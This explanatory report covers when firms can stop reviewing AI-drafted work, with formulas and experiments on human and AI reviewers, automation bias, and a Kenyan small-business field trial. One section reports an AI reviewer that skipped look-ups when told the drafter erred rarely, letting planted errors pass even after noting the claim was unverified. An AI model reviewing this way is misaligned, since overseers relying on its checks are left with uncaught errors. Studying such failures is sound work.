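To find out whether its assistant is good enough to send drafts unread, a firm must check a run of drafts thoroughly and count the errors. If the true error rate were at the threshold of 0.85%, the chance of k correct drafts in a row would be (1 − 0.0085)^k, which falls to 5% at about 350 drafts. If that many drafts turn out clean, the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. Lijo's rule of thumb is that a firm needs 3/q† clean audits before it drops review, where q† is the threshold error rate.

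An assistant accurate enough to use without review will often fail a test that requires 350 correct drafts in a row. If 0.5% of its drafts were wrong, skipping review would be the right decision, but the assistant would pass only about 17% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would pass about 70% of the time. The firm can't use its ordinary review records as audits, because an 8.9-minute check misses one error in six.

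The firm in the example needs nearly two months to collect enough quotations. A firm that sends 20 a month needs a year and a half. The provider will probably have changed the assistant by then, so the firm would have to start collecting again.

The audits must also cover the kind of work that the firm wants to stop checking, because an assistant that has copied 350 addresses correctly may still add up a quotation wrongly. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six document tasks from financial services. All four copied fixed details out of fund documents without a mistake. On the task of checking whether an account balance matched a list of transactions, and calculating any difference, their pooled accuracy was 80%, and one model's was only 32%.

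### How review time limits the speedup

If people review every draft, they can't finish faster than they can review. The best-known figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Experienced professionals set tasks from their own jobs in 44 occupations, and other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, a professional took 404 minutes on average and a grader took 109 minutes to assess the result. The language model GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professional, at about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time.

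Patwardhan and colleagues then imagined a professional who asks GPT-5 for a draft, reviews it, and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The 90-fold gain shrank to 1.12 times, or 1.39 times if the professional keeps asking for new drafts. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, trying one draft first made the professional slower than working alone.

Few people would throw away a whole draft because of one bad paragraph, so Lijo replaces the single estimate with a range. At worst, a professional redoes the 61% of tasks where GPT-5's work wasn't preferred. At best, every draft is usable or takes no time to fix:

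lowest speedup = 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

highest speedup = 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.56

The upper figure doesn't depend on how good the drafts are. A perfect assistant that answered instantly would raise it only to 3.7. GPT-5 is now an old model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that a successor's work was as good as the professional's or better in 84.9% of comparisons. With the same times for drafting and review, that would lift the lower figure to about 2.3 and leave the upper one where it is. (The 39% counts only wins and the 84.9% includes ties, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.)

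The 109 minutes only roughly approximates how long a manager would take to review a draft. Graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its files and compare several pieces of work. A manager who asked for the draft already knows what she wanted, so she may well be faster, which would raise the ceiling. But her review could also take longer, because she has to find anything that could embarrass the firm, while graders only had to judge the work. The range also excludes the cost of errors she misses.

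### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the predictions on AI models rather than people. Some firms now have one AI check another's drafts, and an AI reviewer is convenient to study because the researcher can set the error rate and choose what to tell the reviewer about it. In 540 separate sessions, Claude models drafted or reviewed short briefs with nine figures from three companies' accounts. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up any line in the original accounts, and nine look-ups were enough to check every figure. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average whenever more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

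In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked thoroughly and no wrong figures got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer look-ups on average, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. According to the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of trouble.

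The reviewer missed errors because it didn't check the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. An office that wants a careful AI reviewer should probably leave reassuring statistics out of the instructions rather than rely on a warning about them.

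The reviewer didn't follow the formula for checking time, however. It should have checked a little at low error rates and more at higher ones. Instead, in 96% of reviews where it knew the true rate, it made either no look-ups or all nine, and it switched from none to nine near the rate where a full check became worthwhile. That is a reasonable way to check a short list, because once someone has compared all nine figures with the accounts, there is nothing left to find. The formula assumes that more checking can always find more errors, so it fits a twenty-page tender better than a six-line quotation.

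The experiment used one reviewer model with the costs written into its instructions, so the result partly reflects the model's ability to do arithmetic and act on it. Bookkeepers aren't told what each check of an invoice costs. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so the planted errors were the only ones to find.

### When the checker doesn't pay for the errors

Lijo's checker counts the whole loss from an escaped error, even when it falls on someone else. Employees often have less at stake than the firm. Suppose the quotation firm loses 600 minutes to a wrong quotation but the clerk loses only 60, which she spends on an awkward phone call and an apology. For her, the threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10) = 10%. She knows that 5% of drafts are wrong, but that is below her threshold, so she has no reason to read them.

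Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) build their model around this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Lijo cites their model as the closest to his own, and it can use the same curve for the chance of finding an error. In it, a worker decides whether to hand the task to the AI and how hard to check the result, weighing her own benefit from success against her effort. The firm stands to gain more from success than she does, and to lose more from failure. The model measures benefit in abstract units, so a manager can't use it to work out how many minutes to spend checking, but it includes the decision whether to delegate, which Lijo takes as already made.

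In the basic version of Huang and colleagues' model, a worker does everything herself, hands everything to the AI and checks it, or hands everything over unchecked. A slight change in her skill or in the AI can switch her from one to another. So a firm may see careful work for months and then find that an employee has stopped reading drafts altogether. The switch is more gradual when the model allows her to delegate only part of her work.

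A better assistant can also make the firm's results worse. Someone who does a job well by hand but is bad at spotting the assistant's errors may be tempted to hand the job over when the assistant improves, even though it still makes more mistakes than she does. Lijo's result that a better assistant leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged applies only to people who were already using one.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model with data on one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. Alone, the clinician got 17 completely right, and the AI alone got 14. With the AI's help, the clinician got 15 completely right and took a third less time than when working alone. The example shows how a firm could estimate these numbers from its own records, although one person's results prove nothing about other people.

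In the model, it helps if the firm rewards checking that it can see. The firm could give the clerk paid time for review and have her tick every figure she has compared with the price list. The model leaves out the risk that she might tick the figures without comparing them.

### Busy days and risky drafts

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, independently arrived at the same kind of rule: nobody should check drafts below a certain risk, and above it checking time should grow with the logarithm of the risk. They add that a reviewer's minute costs more when other work is waiting. If delays at the end of the quarter make each minute of checking cost the quotation firm as much as three normally would, the threshold triples to about 2.5%. The best check shrinks from 8.9 minutes to 3.4, and missed errors rise from 1.7 a month to 5. The clerk is right to check more quickly, because a longer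 check would cost the firm more than it saved. But busy periods often bring more difficult jobs too, so checks get shorter when drafts are riskier.

Errors that come back also lengthen the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks return later and need more than two hours of extra work, so the average task takes 51 minutes. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait before work starts of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The wait is longer with AI, even though the average task is quicker, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. When the team is close to overloaded, the time saved matters more and AI shortens the wait.

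They also let the reviewer judge each draft's risk at a glance, which can save a lot of time. Suppose half the quotations are for standard jobs, with errors in 1% of drafts, and the other half are for unusual jobs, with errors in 9%, so the overall rate is still 5%. If the clerk gives each standard draft less than a minute and each unusual one nearly 12, she spends 8.5 fewer hours a month on checking without missing more errors.

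She knows which jobs are unusual, but the assistant's stated confidence may not show her which drafts are likely to contain errors. Ahuja measured how much output a reviewer must read to keep the remaining errors below 1%, if the tool's stated confidence decides what gets read. When the tool gave no confidence, the reviewer had to read everything. When it cited its sources and gave a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Having the tool check its own work as well cut the share to 44%, but took about twice as long and kept errors within the limit in only 16 cases. On summaries of real fund documents, the stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones. So a firm should compare the assistant's confidence with its actual mistakes before letting staff skip the output it rates as certain.

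### Where the formulas may fail

Lijo's paper has a single author, an independent researcher who works on an AI software product and used Claude for much of the research, code and drafting. Anyone can check the algebra, and Bartolucci and Vivo's version supports it. Neither paper tested the rule on people, so they don't show whether office staff check in this way.

The formulas allow one error per draft and treat a repaired draft as sound. A real quotation may have two errors, and a clerk who has fixed one may feel that she is done. Lijo calculated that if the checker stops at the first error she finds, the escape rate is no longer constant. It rises from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are, so slightly more errors get through when the assistant is better. The logarithm also disappears if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve. The finding about misplaced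 trust holds for any curve. Someone who believes the drafts are better than they are never checks more, or lets fewer errors through, than someone who judges them accurately.

The clerk also can't find a context misfit if she doesn't know the missing fact, such as a discount the salesman promised. If a fifth of the errors are of this kind, she will miss two a month however carefully she checks, on top of the 1.7 that she should let through. The remedy is to show the draft to the salesman.

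Firms rarely know c, either. Suppose most wrong quotations lose the firm four hours, but one in fifty leads to a lost contract or a legal dispute that loses it 300 hours. The average loss is close to 600 minutes. A manager who has seen only the four-hour errors will estimate it at 240 minutes, which reduces the calculated best checking time from 8.9 minutes to 4.2. In the GDPval test, experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their speedup figures leave out the losses from such mistakes.

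The assumption that errors are equally easy to find however rare they are has the most evidence against it. Psychologists have known for two decades that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first experiment on this, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times, and asked them at intervals whether they were thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering largely accounted for the extra misses.

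Finding a T is very different from reading a quotation, but boredom probably affects both. If so, κ rises as the assistant improves. Suppose the firm's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the clerk, who now sees fewer errors, takes twice as long to find each one. The threshold doubles to 1.7%, and 3.4 wrong quotations go uncaught each month, twice as many as when the error rate was 5%. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for office drafts, so it could be smaller or larger.

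People may miss many errors even when they are told how common errors are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells, knowing that 10% were cancerous. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because most of them made the same mistake. In a field experiment where 20% of the cells to be sorted were cancerous, the work also included practice pictures, with the right answer shown after each one. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice pictures were cancerous, but they also raised more false alarms. An office could try the same method by planting known errors in drafts and telling the clerk which ones she missed, as long as someone removes the errors before the quotations go to customers.

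## Experiments on whether people catch the tool's errors

Researchers know the right answers in an experiment, so they can count the errors that people miss. Surveys and a firm's own records leave those errors out. The participants in the experiments below were consultants, executives, students and members of the public. None of the experiments took place in a small non-technical firm, so the results apply to a dental practice or a letting agency only by analogy.

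### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Every consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a few short videos and documents on how to write prompts.

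About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers at least 30% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone gave it only the instructions and the files. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. According to Harvard's D3 Institute in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly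 but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong choice of brand.

| Group | Right recommendation | Average time | Score for coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

GPT-4's figures were correct, so checking them against the spreadsheet would not have exposed this error. A consultant had to read the interviews and ask whether they changed the conclusion. A language-model assistant in an office could make the same kind of mistake by comparing two suppliers' price lists and overlooking an email from one of them announcing a price rise.

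Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand. The overview didn't help them and may have made their results worse, though chance could explain the gap between the two GPT-4 groups (p = 0.08). By Lijo's break-even formula, using GPT-4 on this case saved time only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 48 minutes to fix, which isn't much longer than the 38 minutes the whole task took by hand.

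The wrong answers were also persuasive. Other consultants and business students scored how coherent and convincing each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the consultants, wrong recommendations from the GPT-4 groups scored about 7 out of 10, while right ones from people without AI scored about 6. A manager who reads only the finished memo could therefore prefer the wrong recommendation, and she would need the interviews as well to judge better.

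*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among people asked to evaluate AI answers. As the questions became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The researchers also changed the scoring method between rounds, so the denser questions may not be the only cause.

It is less clear why the consultants followed GPT-4. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have decided that an exercise didn't deserve more time. Lijo points out that someone with little to lose would check little even if they knew how often the tool was wrong, and that the published data can't separate the two explanations. The consultants did have something at stake, although no client would lose money on a bad recommendation. Those who made an honest effort received recognition that counted towards their annual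 bonus, the bottom 5% lost that recognition, and supervisors heard about the top 20%.

The experiment contains only one case of this kind, and the researchers picked it because GPT-4 would fail it. The experiment therefore measures how much harm a failure does, but not how often failures occur in ordinary consulting. A current model might well notice the clue in the interviews.

### Executives and a share price

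In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the chip maker Nvidia's recent share price. Each privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then asked ChatGPT about the share without speaking to colleagues, while the other half discussed it in small groups without ChatGPT. Everyone then made a second forecast.

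*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

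The finding about accuracy is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they all forecast the price of the same share. If Nvidia's price mostly ended up below people's first forecasts, then raising a forecast usually made it less accurate and lowering it usually made it more accurate, however good the reasons. If the price had risen far above those forecasts instead, the ChatGPT group could have been more accurate. The experiment would have to cover many shares to show which kind of advice makes forecasts more accurate.

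The experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT changed people's opinions, and of the direction of that change. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models project past trends in share prices too far, forecast returns that are too high, and give ranges that are too narrow. An executive who asks such a model about a rising share is likely to become more optimistic. The use of decimals is harder to interpret as a measure of overconfidence, since someone could copy a figure from ChatGPT while doubting it.

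The executives also had no document that could prove the advice wrong. An owner who asks an assistant how many staff she will need next summer is in the same position, because she can check last year's figures but not the forecast.

### Law students with the case files

People did much better in an experiment reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments over unpaid debts, and its staff have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. The court should have refused the request in 4% of them and awarded less money in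 10%.

They built an assistant that works through the requirements one at a time. For each one, it searches the case files, which average 55 pages, and extracts relevant quotations and tables. The software then discards any extract that it can't find in the original files. The language model GPT-4.1 uses the remaining extracts to generate a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and a short explanation. The reviewer sees the quotations and can open the page that each one comes from. The assistant can still misread or overlook a passage, but it is much less likely to quote something that isn't in the files.

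The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of last payment, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Evidence for the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
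| Evidence for the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Evidence of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

With the assistant, students' average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and they took a quarter less time over each requirement. They did better than either students or the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although their lead over the assistant was small and not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly. They lost less accuracy this way than they gained from its correct recommendations.

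The figures are less reassuring for some of the rarer defects. Six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case with a gap in the evidence of who had owned the debt, and each group found only three. Nineteen reviews involved missing evidence for the debtor's address, of which students working alone found 13 and students with the assistant found 12. A difference of one is too small to show an effect, but automation bias could cause such a result if people look less carefully at whatever the tool hasn't flagged.

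### Why the students did better than the consultants

The students answered narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether the files support the date of the last payment. For each answer, the assistant pointed to a page that could confirm or contradict it. The consultants had one broad question, and nothing on the screen directed them to the interviews.

The assistant helped most on requirements that made the students search many pages for a fact. Finding a date in 55 pages takes minutes, but checking a date the assistant has found takes seconds. The assistant made almost no difference to accuracy when students only had to compare the amount requested with the original complaint, because they already knew where to look. A letting agent could likewise use an assistant to find the notice period in each of forty leases, provided that it shows her the clause. She couldn't check its answer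 the same way if she asked which of the forty tenants is likely to leave, because no clause contains that information.

The two experiments also differed in how often the tool was right. The court assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while the consultants' case was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The students were also trained in what to look for. A checklist and page references might therefore have helped the consultants less than they helped the students. Both groups of students had the checklist, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their success was due to it.

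*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 harder questions, on which the model had low confidence. The model had answered 76 of them incorrectly. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but hardly helped where it was wrong. Even on these questions, people who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not.

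That is a problem for a common form of escalation, in which the tool passes low-confidence cases to an employee. If the employee sees the tool's likely answer beside the case, she may repeat its mistake. A firm could send her the case and the documents first, and show her the tool's answer only after she has recorded her own.

### Warnings, sources and explanations

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from AI. It distinguishes doubting an answer from checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. Most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer, so it is often unclear at which step an intervention worked or failed.

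General warnings have the weakest record. In one experiment in the review, showing medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to whether they took its advice on a diagnosis. In another, people who read material discrediting AI as a source of information trusted AI less in general, but particular false claims generated by AI influenced them as much as before.

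A measure can also make people rely less on a tool without helping them judge its advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from a law-school admission test or estimated quantities from pictures, with advice from a language model. The researchers tried showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words the model was unsure of, and giving advice that only hinted at the answer. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions they felt more confident after a poor decision. In an office, a clerk who distrusts every draft will catch more errors but also waste time rewriting correct ones.

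Showing sources works better. In the experiment that Blanchard and colleagues consider the clearest on this point, explanations alone made people rely more on the AI's answers, right or wrong. Sources and visible contradictions in the AI's explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation makes it feel complete. But in an experiment with mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, perhaps because anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it hits a wall.

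Telling people where the tool tends to fail also seems to help. In an experiment covering three kinds of task, people who read descriptions of the AI's typical errors found more of those errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues call such descriptions promising but say the evidence is limited. For the quotation firm, a useful notice might read "The assistant often leaves out delivery charges for islands". Somebody has to record the assistant's mistakes to write such a notice, and update the record when the provider changes the model.

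A tool that answers accurately on its own may still not help the person using it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. So even a fair test by a provider can overstate how accurate the tool will be in a firm, because the testers may have given the model more complete descriptions than a busy receptionist would.

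### Making people think before they accept

Some researchers have tried to slow people down with cognitive forcing functions, which require them to think about the AI's work before going on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested these functions on 214 people doing office-style writing tasks with planted errors. In one task, participants had to analyse a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and participants decided whether the work was ready to use.

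Before deciding, one group looked for the plan's unstated assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both seemed no better and possibly worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a manager who asks staff which procedure they like may choose the wrong one.

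A question about assumptions seems well suited to the consultants' case, where GPT-4's answer rested on the assumption that the spreadsheet contained all the important facts. The question may become less effective if people see it on every draft and learn to click past it. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on nutrition decisions, in which people disliked the forcing functions that most reduced overreliance.

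Another common suggestion is to decide before seeing the AI's advice, so that its answer doesn't become the starting point. The executives in the Nvidia experiment each wrote down a forecast first, and those in the ChatGPT group still moved theirs by $5.11 on average. They might have moved further without writing one first, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step. Deciding first may work better when people can look up the right answer if theirs differs from the tool's. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so it suits a few important decisions better than a daily pile of letters.

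A manager may be able to spot overreliance by watching how people work. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, started without reading the task properly and kept going back to the model. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. The others read carefully first and moved through the material in small steps. This doesn't prove that careful reading prevents errors, since careful people may differ in other ways, but a supervisor can see whether someone opened the original document.

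### When errors are rare

People in experiments usually see far more errors than office workers do. The model was wrong on 62% of the low-confidence questions, and the consultants' case was designed to make the model fail. In an office where one draft in a hundred is wrong, people may catch a much smaller share of the errors.

In Epping and colleagues' study, students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the cells they sorted were cancerous. Other students sorted cells from the same collection of pictures, but 90% of theirs were cancerous. They missed few cancerous cells but often called healthy ones cancerous. The students could see differences between the cells, but they leaned towards whichever answer was usually right. Tiredness can't fully explain this, because both groups sorted the same number of pictures and erred in opposite directions. An office worker who has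 approved two hundred correct letters may lean towards approving the next one in the same way.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem if they vote. Epping and colleagues show why with a simple formula. If each person has a chance p of being right and judges independently, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each reviewer has a less than even chance of catching an error, a majority of three catches fewer errors than one reviewer alone. Someone who misses 51.1% of errors finds 48.9% of them, and a majority of three such people, working independently, would find about 48.4%. If any one of them can stop a letter, an error escapes only when all three miss it. The probability of that is 0.511³, or 13%, so they would find 87%. Real colleagues would find fewer because they tend to overlook the same things, and this rule would also stop more letters that are fine.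 But for catching rare errors, a firm is better off letting any reviewer hold a draft back than requiring a majority.

An experiment on rare errors in office drafts would have to be large. Measuring a miss rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points requires participants to encounter about 80 errors. If one draft in a hundred contains an error, they would have to review about 8,000 drafts. Planting an error in every second or third draft makes the experiment small enough to run, but participants soon learn to expect errors.

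### What a few hours in an experiment leave out

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. An AI reviewer that Lijo tested caught 89% of the planted errors that replaced one company's figure with another's, probably because the same number then appeared twice in the draft. It caught only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. People may show a similar pattern, so the share of errors caught in an experiment depends partly on which errors the researchers planted.

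It is harder to say how low stakes affect the results. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews in which people said they checked AI output less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the task. That suggests participants in an experiment would check less carefully than someone writing to an important client. But participants know that researchers are studying them, and often that their job is to judge the AI's work. They may therefore check more carefully than a receptionist who is trying to finish a reply while three people wait, and who may not think to check whether it is true.

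In experiments with invented companies, participants also lack the knowledge that staff have of their own firm. Even if they read less attentively, people in small firms may therefore catch output that doesn't fit the firm's situation, which participants would miss.

An experiment lasting a few hours can't show what habits people form or how long they stay careful after finding an error. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Staff might stop checking after months of good drafts, or they might learn which kinds of draft need a second look. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, whose staff would use the assistant on real cases.

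## Field experiments in firms given an assistant

In a field experiment, researchers give an assistant to randomly chosen real firms and compare their results with those of similar firms that don't get one. This can show effects on sales and profits that an afternoon's exercise can't. Researchers can rarely count errors, though, because nobody knows the right answer to a question such as whether a café should change its menu. The field experiment whose participants most resemble ordinary small firms without software staff took place in Kenya.

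### Business advice over WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 small-business owners that ran from May to November 2023. Two thirds sold food or clothes or ran farms. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and profits averaged about 19,550 shillings a month, or roughly $120. The researchers gave 322 owners free use of an assistant on WhatsApp and sent the other 318 links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a placebo, because hardly anyone reads such guides and only one owner mentioned them later.

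The assistant ran on GPT-4 and had instructions to advise Kenyan owners with limited resources, avoid costly solutions and offer three to five suggestions at a time. Owners could type a suggestion's number to get more detail. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

The researchers surveyed owners four times over the next two months about their revenue and profit, and combined the answers into one index. The table gives the assistant's effect on that index in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary between firms. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect.

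| Owners | Effect of the assistant | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 |
| Above the median beforehand | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gap between the two halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.013 |

The assistant made no detectable difference on average, but owners who had started below the median did worse with it. The final article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that their loss was nearly 10%, that owners above the median may have gained over 15%, and that the gap between the two groups was over 0.20 standard deviations.

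The researchers compared the owners in each half with others in the same half who had received the guides, so the result can't be due to the tendency of firms that start badly to recover by themselves and of firms that start well to slip back.

### What the owners did with the advice

The two halves used the assistant in much the same way. The median owner in each sent eight or nine messages. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's messages which half the owner belonged to. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group, and adding the assistant's answers did not improve its accuracy.

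The two halves differed in what they did after getting advice. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions and could act on only a few. In the surveys, owners described the changes they had made in their own words, and Otis and colleagues searched these descriptions for mentions of discounts and advertising. Among weaker owners, 41% of those with the guides mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53% of those with the assistant.

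Stronger owners with the assistant more often described changes that suited their trade. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. About 11% of the stronger owners with the assistant mentioned it without being asked about it, compared with under 3% of the weaker owners who had it.

A price cut can easily reduce profit. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 shillings. If it cuts the price to 90, it makes 10 and has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. At 85, it has to sell four times as many.

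But discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. Among stronger owners with the guides, 55% mentioned them, slightly more than among weaker owners with the assistant. The same advice may suit a shop with healthy margins but hurt one that barely covers its costs. The researchers didn't measure whether the discounts caused the weaker owners' losses.

### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

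Otis and colleagues published two of the conversations in full. The first is with a milk seller from the weaker half. His supplier had raised its price, he had raised his own, and customers were leaving. He chose "flexible pricing" from the assistant's list, and the assistant's further suggestions included a free litre with every ten and occasional buy-one-get-one-free offers. A seller loses money on every buy-one-get-one-free sale unless the milk costs him less than half his selling price, and this seller's costs had just gone up.

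He then asked what else he could sell, and chose other dairy products from the assistant's next list. Later he reported that he couldn't find a reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. The assistant suggested trade shows, surveys and free samples. When he then said that yoghurt hadn't worked, it suggested cheese, ice cream and training workshops, among other things. The assistant had sensibly advised him to start with small quantities, but it never asked what storage he had or who bought his milk, even though its instructions told it to find out about the business before giving advice.

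The second conversation is with the owner of a fast-food place beside a minibus terminus, who was in the stronger half. The assistant's first suggestions included an unusual menu, a loyalty programme and community events. The owner objected that new dishes would cost more to make and that customers on low or middle incomes might not pay higher prices. The assistant then suggested cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. When the owner asked how many customers a new menu would win or lose, the assistant replied that it couldn't say without data.

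The owner discussed the ideas with staff, tried one special meal, found the returns "quite fair" and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant advised adding one or two dishes at a time and asking customers what they thought. The owner pointed out that many customers were passengers passing through, so their opinions might not be a reliable guide.

Both owners received ordinary advice, but the fast-food owner tested it against facts the assistant didn't have. The researchers chose these conversations as examples and gave no profit figures for either business, so it isn't certain that the more sceptical owner did better.

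### How far to trust the split

The more subgroups researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. Otis and colleagues registered three comparisons in advance, by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. If none of these mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level. Only earlier performance showed a difference, which remained significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.03). After a similar correction, the evidence is stronger for the weaker owners' loss (p = 0.02) than for the stronger owners' gain (p = 0.09).

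Some of the researchers' choices also affect the result. They had registered four versions of the performance index, and the two that used a log-like scale gave the weakest results. They had good reason to prefer the other two, because a log-like scale exaggerates the importance of firms that report no income. Owners reported their own revenue and profit, and the surveys stopped after two months, when a new product might not yet have paid for itself.

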